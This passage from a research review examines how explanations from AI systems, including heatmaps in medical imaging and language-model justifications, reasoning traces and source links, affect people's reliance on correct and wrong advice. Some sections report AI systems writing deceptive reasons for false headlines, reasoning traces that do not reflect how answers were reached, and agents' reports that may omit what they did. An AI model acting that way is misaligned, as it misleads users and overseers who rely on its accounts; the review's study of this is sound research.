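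The heatmaps may have been too vague to serve as a warning. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, point out that a heatmap shows which area of an image influenced a model's output but not which feature in that area did. A doctor who finds something medically relevant in the highlighted area will assume that the model used it. On a chest X-ray, the ribs lie over the lungs, so a doctor could easily mistake a highlight on bone for one on diseased lung.

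Written reasons did no better in a prescribing experiment. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician judged five cases alone and 12 with a simulated AI, whose top recommendation was right in eight and wrong in four. Some recommendations came with four facts from the patient's history, and others with prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. The researchers also included an empty explanation, which contained only the statement that the AI had used the patient's diagnosis codes.

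Five specialists had rated every drug for every patient. A clinician scored 1 for choosing a drug the specialists considered best, 0.5 for a fair choice and 0 for a poor one. The average score without AI was 0.357.

| Explanation | Score with a right recommendation | Score with a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
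| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Across all 12 cases, clinicians scored 0.356 with the AI, almost exactly what they scored alone. They would have scored 0.667 by accepting every recommendation.

Clinicians scored lowest when wrong recommendations came with facts from the patient's history, and this score was significantly lower than the score without AI. It was not significantly lower than the score for wrong recommendations with no explanation (0.262 against 0.298). The experiment therefore shows that the facts failed to protect clinicians from bad advice, but not that they made the advice more harmful. The low scores overall also suggest that many clinicians disagreed with the five specialists about which drug was best. Because the patients were invented, there were no treatment outcomes to show who was right.

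Some explanations may expose one kind of error and hide another. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists who used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. One kind of explanation let them check individual lesions and catch mistakes there, but it did not let them evaluate the AI's logic for the overall stage. They most trusted an explanation that resembled their own clinical reasoning.

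### Accuracy, confidence and speed

Chanda and colleagues built an AI that labels features dermatologists look for in a melanoma, such as grey patterns, and outlines them on the image. In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and its explanation. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for melanomas and harmless moles.

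| | Alone | With the AI's diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreed with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12 per cent and their trust in the AI by about 18 per cent. The small rise in accuracy and the larger rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses could both be due to chance. Extra confidence without extra accuracy could do harm if it stops a doctor from asking a colleague. Some of the added confidence may have come from practice, since everyone saw the explanations last.

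In the final stage, the clinicians could also see how certain the AI was, but this made no difference to their trust. Their average trust score was 6.95 for diagnoses the AI was confident about and 6.96 for the others.

A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a significant benefit, of 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations. Together, the two results suggest that this unusually well-designed explanation helps a little. Heatmaps look less promising. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the AI's predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not significant. As in the pooled experiments with lay people,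 most of the improvement came from the AI's advice.

Explanations can also change how quickly doctors accept advice, without changing how confident they feel. In a 2022 experiment, 220 physicians read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six of the X-rays. Some physicians saw boxes drawn around the suspicious area. The others saw a typical X-ray of the condition the AI had named, for comparison.

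When the advice was right, physicians with boxes gave the correct diagnosis 92.8 per cent of the time, against 85.3 per cent for those with comparison images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians with boxes spent about four seconds less considering the advice and accepted it faster, whether it was right or wrong. The two groups did not differ reliably in confidence or in how useful they found the AI.

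A hospital that looked only at accuracy would have good reason to choose the boxes. But the physicians who saw them were right about 76 per cent of the time overall, almost exactly as often as the simulated AI, so they added little of their own. Because the experiment had no group without explanations, it can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation.

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, compared a wider range of explanations in a study of 41 medical practitioners who often used decision-support tools. According to Lu's *Clinical decision support*, participants confirmed or rejected prescriptions with help from a mock-up of a familiar tool. The AI's recommendations, some right and some wrong, came with either no explanation or a local, example-based, counterfactual or global one.

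Practitioners found two of the four kinds easier to understand, but Naiseh and colleagues warn that explanations in general can lead to over-reliance. How much an explanation seemed to help practitioners calibrate their trust depended on its kind and on whether the design suited their job. Lu lists the trust measure as self-reported, so these results are better evidence of what practitioners want than of what helps them catch a bad prescription. *Clinicians’ Voice* (2024) summarises the follow-up interviews, in which practitioners wanted to know what data the model was trained on and how recent it was, asked for guidance on reading the explanations, and worried that the tool would add to their workload.

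### Rejecting good advice

Professionals can also rely on AI too little, and for some specialists this is a much bigger problem than relying on it too much. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After each rating, the dermatologists saw a simulated AI's rating on the same scale, without an explanation, and could change their answer. They knew that the AI was about 80 per cent accurate.

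The dermatologists corrected only 10 per cent of their mistakes when the AI was right (RAIR) and kept 85.6 per cent of their right answers when it was wrong (RSR). They mostly ignored the AI, so the high RSR is not evidence of good judgement. The two rates add up to about 0.96, which gives no sign that they could tell the AI's right advice from its wrong advice.

Participants erred far more often by keeping a wrong answer despite correct AI advice (1,245 cases) than by abandoning a correct answer after wrong advice (82 cases). Their accuracy rose from about 64 to 65 per cent, but would have reached 79 per cent if they had followed the AI every time.

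The scoring probably made the dermatologists look somewhat more stubborn than they were. Küper and colleagues counted any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" after a correct warning was still marked wrong. On a finer measure, weight of advice, they responded slightly more to correct advice than to wrong advice.

The dermatologists were much more cautious than the physicians in the X-ray experiment, who followed most of the wrong advice. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before the advice appeared, whereas the physicians looked at the X-ray first but did not record a diagnosis. Anchoring could therefore explain part of the difference. Experience could also contribute, because the dermatologists had worked in their field for 15 years on average, and most of the physicians were still in training.

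Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI had higher RAIR and lower RSR. Those with more years of experience trusted it a little less and had lower RAIR and higher RSR. Both results reflect how readily dermatologists accepted advice in general, and neither trust nor experience seems to have made them better at telling right advice from wrong.

An explanation that merely raised trust could therefore have improved these dermatologists' decisions, but it would be harmful with Jabbour's biased models.

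### Specialists, other doctors and the public

Researchers disagree about whether explanations help specialists or non-specialists more. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave chest X-rays to radiologists and to physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Marking the relevant area on the image improved the non-radiologists' performance by 5.7 per cent. Radiologists improved by 3.4 per cent, which was not statistically significant. These results don't establish that the two groups differ, because the gap between their improvements may be due to chance.

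By contrast, Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians with more experience of examining skin lesions under magnification tended to gain more from explanations, although the correlation was weak (0.2). Clinicians who rarely did such examinations were the most accurate when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, and their accuracy fell the most when they also saw explanations.

The two results are compatible if explanations affect people differently depending on how much they know. All the advice in Gaube and colleagues' experiment was correct, so anything that made physicians accept more of it would improve their accuracy, and those who knew least had the most to gain. Chanda and colleagues' AI made mistakes, and a clinician needs to know what a melanoma looks like to notice that an outlined feature isn't there. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat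 screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but it too tested only correct advice.

Specialists seem to notice more wrong advice than their decisions reflect. In the X-ray experiment with boxes and comparison images, radiologists rated wrong advice 1.23 points less useful than right advice, on a scale from −4 to 4. The difference for other physicians was 0.39 points.

Seniority made little difference to how much dermatologists gained from the AI in Küper and colleagues' study. Those with up to five years of experience gained 0.7 percentage points and those with more gained 1.1, a difference well within chance. Familiarity with machine learning does not guarantee better decisions either. In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those who were not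 at all familiar. The extremely familiar group rated the recommendations as more useful but made worse choices. However, clinicians assessed their own familiarity, and the researchers recruited partly through social media, so it is hard to know how much this group understood about machine learning.

Members of the public get the same kind of advice but have even less to check it against. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI's predictions for 15 skin lesions. Each screen had a melanoma score, a heatmap and a reliability score based on how closely the image resembled the model's training images. Before they began, some people saw that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the prediction a great deal.

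This warning made some difference to how well people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance, but only on some measures and only compared with people who had seen no example predictions. Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 lesions, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the correct diagnoses. They also gave nearly the same ratings for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. The study can't show whether lay people accept more wrong advice than dermatologists do, because participants only rated the AI and made no diagnoses themselves.

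### From sample cases to daily work

Nearly all of these results come from people judging a few cases on a screen. Gaube and colleagues wrote in 2023 that few studies had examined what such products do in ordinary clinical settings, and that the findings were inconclusive. Testing a model on real patients doesn't necessarily show how clinicians would use it. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared an AI with dermatologists at several German centres, but did not test how the AI's advice would affect their decisions.

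Doctors who use one system for months can learn its tendencies, which short experiments hardly allow. Jacobs and colleagues even told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, to stop them from forming a view of any one model's accuracy. A doctor who used the biased pneumonia model for several months might well notice that it rated pneumonia as likely in almost every patient over 80, but she would have little chance of noticing this in nine cases.

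However, learning depends on finding out what was wrong with the patient, and clinicians get that information unevenly. If a dermatologist removes a lesion because the AI called it malignant, she learns from the laboratory report whether it was. If she and the AI agree that a melanoma is harmless, she may not discover the mistake for months, or ever if the patient goes elsewhere. Because she will learn about the AI's false alarms much faster than about the cancers it misses, she could end up trusting it too little when it flags a lesion and too much when it doesn't.

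The mix of cases also differs between the test and the clinic, and as with the flight delays in Hullman and colleagues' example, a warning is less likely to be right when the event is rare. If an AI correctly classifies 80 per cent of melanomas and 80 per cent of harmless moles, its warnings are right 80 per cent of the time in a test where half the lesions are melanomas, but only about 8 per cent of the time in a clinic where 2 per cent are. A dermatologist who dismissed most warnings in the test would be under-relying on the AI, but dismissing most of them in the clinic after a careful look might be sensible.

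Responsibility for real patients could make doctors rely on AI either less or more. Jacobs and colleagues paid participants with a $20 gift card, and nobody's health depended on the answers. A doctor with a real patient has more reason to check the AI's advice, just as people in the maze experiments over-relied less when a bonus raised the stakes. But she also has less time to check when other patients are waiting, and automation bias may grow when an AI is usually right. If she might have to justify overruling a recorded warning, following it may feel safer even when she doubts it.

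A physician can also examine the patient again or order another test, which a questionnaire doesn't allow. These checks provide evidence about the illness, whereas a heatmap only describes the model. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a more realistic setting, in which physicians assessed six patients with sepsis in a simulated intensive-care unit. They examined a mannequin and reviewed the patient's data before a nurse, played by a researcher, asked them what to prescribe.

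How often doctors accepted advice in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how often they would accept it at work. The failure of heatmaps to expose biased models is more likely to occur there too, because looking at a highlighted area for longer doesn't reveal what the model detected in it. To check this with its own staff and system, a hospital would have to record some diagnoses before the advice appears and compare them with later test results. Otherwise it could use an AI for years, as aid planners have used Foresight, without learning whether anyone disregards its mistakes.

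## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

A language model's explanation of its own answer is more text from the same model, and it can sound convincing whether or not the answer is right. In most experiments, such explanations have led people to accept more of the model's answers, including wrong ones. Documents that people can read for themselves have usually helped them catch errors more than these explanations have.

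The loan officer's bar chart is calculated by a method such as LIME, which may approximate the model poorly, but an engineer can measure the error. Suppose the bank switches to a language model that reads the whole file and writes, "Reject, because existing debts are high for this income." Nothing guarantees that this sentence describes what produced the recommendation. The model may have based the recommendation on the applicant's postcode and then written the kind of reason loan officers usually give.

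An unfaithful reason can still be useful, a quality that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls utility. For example, the sentence about debts might remind the officer of the letter showing that the applicant has cleared them.

Many users take a language model's explanation as an account of how the model works. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Many of them, especially those who knew little about language models, thought its responses were fairly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew more disagreed strongly. One said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

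A language model's answer can come with several kinds of support, each of which gives the officer something different to check.

| What the screen adds | Example | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Justification, written after the answer | "Reject, because existing debts are high for this income." | Whether the reason is true and supports the answer |
| Reasoning trace, written before the answer | "Income is £30,000. Debts look high. No missed payments, though. On balance, reject." | Whether each step follows |
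| Source link | A link to the applicant's credit report | Whether the report supports the claim |
| Verbal doubt | "I'm not sure, but I would reject." | Nothing directly, though it may prompt her to look further |

### Justifications and source links

Kim and colleagues tested justifications and links in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta gave its answer to each question and was right half the time. Its answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, links to three web pages, both, or neither. The researchers generated the paragraphs with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

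| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

With no support, people agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

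Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 5, and Kim and colleagues report no reliable difference between the two increases. Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions that might have exposed mistakes. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no support, 65 per cent of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28 per cent when it included an explanation.

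People agreed more with right answers and less with wrong ones when the answers included links, which is what designers want from an explanation. But when answers included both links and an explanation, people accepted nearly 9 percentage points more of the wrong ones than with links alone, yet rated the answers as better justified.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One of them said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier. However, 19 participants said they had rejected answers that contradicted themselves. Kim and colleagues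 suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, though this wouldn't have helped with the other nine explanations.

### Do links help if few people open them?

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. People opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly in 37.0 per cent of cases, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but ignored them and 19.5 per cent for those without links. By a rough calculation, a little over half of the benefit of providing links came from the quarter of cases in which someone opened one. The small advantage of people who ignored the links over people who had none could be due to chance. People chose whether to open a link, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

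When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a link gave the wrong answer 63 per cent of the time. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but chatbots sometimes link to pages that don't support what they say, and someone who never opens the link won't find out. Links made people more confident even when Theta was wrong. When its wrong answers came without an explanation, adding links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

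### Fact-checking with explanations or evidence

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 80 online workers each judged 20 claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. One group saw only the claims. Others also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by GPT-3.5 (an earlier OpenAI model) based on those passages, or both. A final group saw GPT-3.5's arguments for and against each claim.

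| What people saw | Correct when GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

(The columns sort the claims by whether the ordinary explanation reached the right verdict, including for groups that never saw it.)

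People were about as accurate with explanations (74 per cent) as with passages (73 per cent), and took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But people with explanations did worse than people with no help on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong. They would also have been more accurate overall if they had accepted every explanation, since 78 per cent of the explanations were right.

If people kept responding as they did here, those with explanations would judge more claims correctly than those with passages once the model was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. If it were right 95 per cent of the time, people with explanations would judge about 84 per cent of claims correctly, against 78 per cent for people with passages. But people with explanations would still miss about two-thirds of the model's errors, while those with passages would misjudge fewer than half of the same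 claims. A newspaper might therefore prefer explanations for checking hundreds of minor claims, but not for checking an accusation that could end someone's career.

Adding the explanation to the passages didn't significantly improve people's accuracy. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Showing arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but people then made more mistakes on claims where the ordinary explanation was right. Sometimes GPT-3.5 generated a concession instead of an argument for its assigned side, which was a useful clue.

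In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Qwen2.5-14B, a language model from 2024, gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage showing how certain it was. People could click to open the two documents behind the verdict on the same screen, which made the evidence easier to reach than a link does. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents. For each claim, people chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

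| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Neither kind of explanation reliably changed how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were correct or incorrect. All three groups used correct verdicts about twice as often as incorrect ones. All but three people opened at least one document, and participants named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else.

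Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence supports good decisions and may keep explanations from causing over-reliance. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. The rates aren't comparable with those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because unsure participants in this one could choose more research without saying that the AI was wrong.

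The design may also have encouraged people to read the documents, because it put them on the screen and had the explanations refer to them directly. People with explanations still opened fewer documents, perhaps because a summary seemed enough. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants judged the documents by whether they contained statistics, which an unreliable source can also supply.

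### Length and expressions of doubt

A longer explanation gives people more to check, but it can also make them more confident for no good reason. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The internal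 confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that their explanations did not convey.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest responses.

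The researchers also had the models word the same answers as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely, so these phrases can mislead if they don't match the model's chance of being right. The researchers then selected, from the existing responses, only those where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, nobody used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

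Judging the AI more accurately didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer correctly themselves. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Outside the experiment, someone who reads "I'm not sure" can look the answer up or ask an expert, so wording that reflects the model's uncertainty may be more useful than this result suggests.

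### Explanations for false claims

A language model can write a reason for almost any answer. For *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, a 2020 language model, complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." for both true and false headlines. They asked 589 people to rate how true each headline seemed from 1 to 5. Participants then saw the AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their rating. About half the participants also saw GPT-3's reason.

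A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected. When given a deceptive reason, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more.

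Bad logic made the reasons less persuasive. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the reason, even if true, would not have proved the verdict. The effect was not significant for true headlines.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The deceptive explanations weren't necessarily better arguments, because someone who already doubts a false headline has little reason to change her rating when the AI correctly calls it false, but can raise it a lot when the AI calls it true.

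Checking such explanations is hard even for researchers. All the researchers in the study independently checked the explanations, including those for a separate set of trivia questions. Yet one of their examples of a deceptive explanation is the true statement that an aircraft's black box is bright orange.

### Reasoning shown on the screen

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but the answer may not depend on it in the way a reader would expect. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems with reasoning that a program could check. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Other models, trained on partly scrambled reasoning, were nearly as accurate even though none of their written reasoning passed the check. The paper cautions that invalid written reasoning doesn't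 rule out useful reasoning inside the model. For a user, though, a bad step is weaker evidence of a wrong answer than it would be in a student's homework.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether reasoning traces help people who can't easily solve the problem themselves. The study gave 125 people who had finished secondary school eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were right. One group saw the full trace, and another saw a summary, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users.

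| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a full trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. They accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones, the same gap as with arguments for and against. For full traces, these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. With only 25 people in each group, many of the differences could be due to chance.

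People's opinions of the traces were a poor guide to whether the traces helped them judge answers correctly. They found traces helpful in 56.5 per cent of cases and justifications helpful in 83.0 per cent. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly, compared with 67 per cent judged correctly when they did not find it helpful.

The results of a larger experiment were less favourable to displayed reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to decide which job candidates to hire, with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants made a decision, saw the advice and decided again. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI had the same ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality,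 the most important of the three, and knew that the AI didn't have it.

| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

The loan officer is in the same position when she has a letter that the model hasn't seen. The reasoning on her screen may be sensible given the information the model has but still lead her to give the letter too little weight. Shortening the reasoning didn't fix this in the experiment. However, the smaller gain in accuracy may partly reflect a better start, because it is measured from the first 20 candidates, where displayed reasoning had slightly improved people's decisions.

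People also read reasoning less critically when they agree with the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted errors in chains of reasoning. People who agreed with the model's verdict trusted it more and were less likely to notice the errors.

Designers have tried to make reasoning traces easier to inspect. *ReTrace* (2025) turned them into interactive diagrams, but participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text, so the diagrams could barely improve accuracy. *Watching AI Think* (2026) reports that letting people edit the model's reasoning gave them more confidence and a stronger sense of control. Neither result shows that these designs help people catch more errors.

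### When the model knows more than the user

The loan officer can check a sentence about debts against the credit report, but someone who asks a language model about advanced physics may not be able to judge any step of its explanation. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged the answer correctly 47 per cent of the time with no explanation and 59 per cent with a full trace. Even with the trace, they were only 9 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss.

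Such a user can still check part of an answer by looking for contradictions, redoing a calculation or seeing whether a source contains the figure that the model attributes to it. These checks can catch a false statement but not an important omission. If the model's paragraph to the loan officer doesn't mention the letter, the recommendation may be wrong even if every sentence is true and every link works.

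Omissions matter even more when an AI agent works for hours and then reports what it did. The agent is justifying its own work, and the reader may not have watched any of the steps. Links to the files it changed and the tests it ran could serve as sources, if the agent doesn't choose which to include. None of these experiments tested such reports. The closest is Ghosh and colleagues' study of people reviewing a language model's plan and draft, in which extra questions about the plan didn't reliably help people reject flawed drafts.
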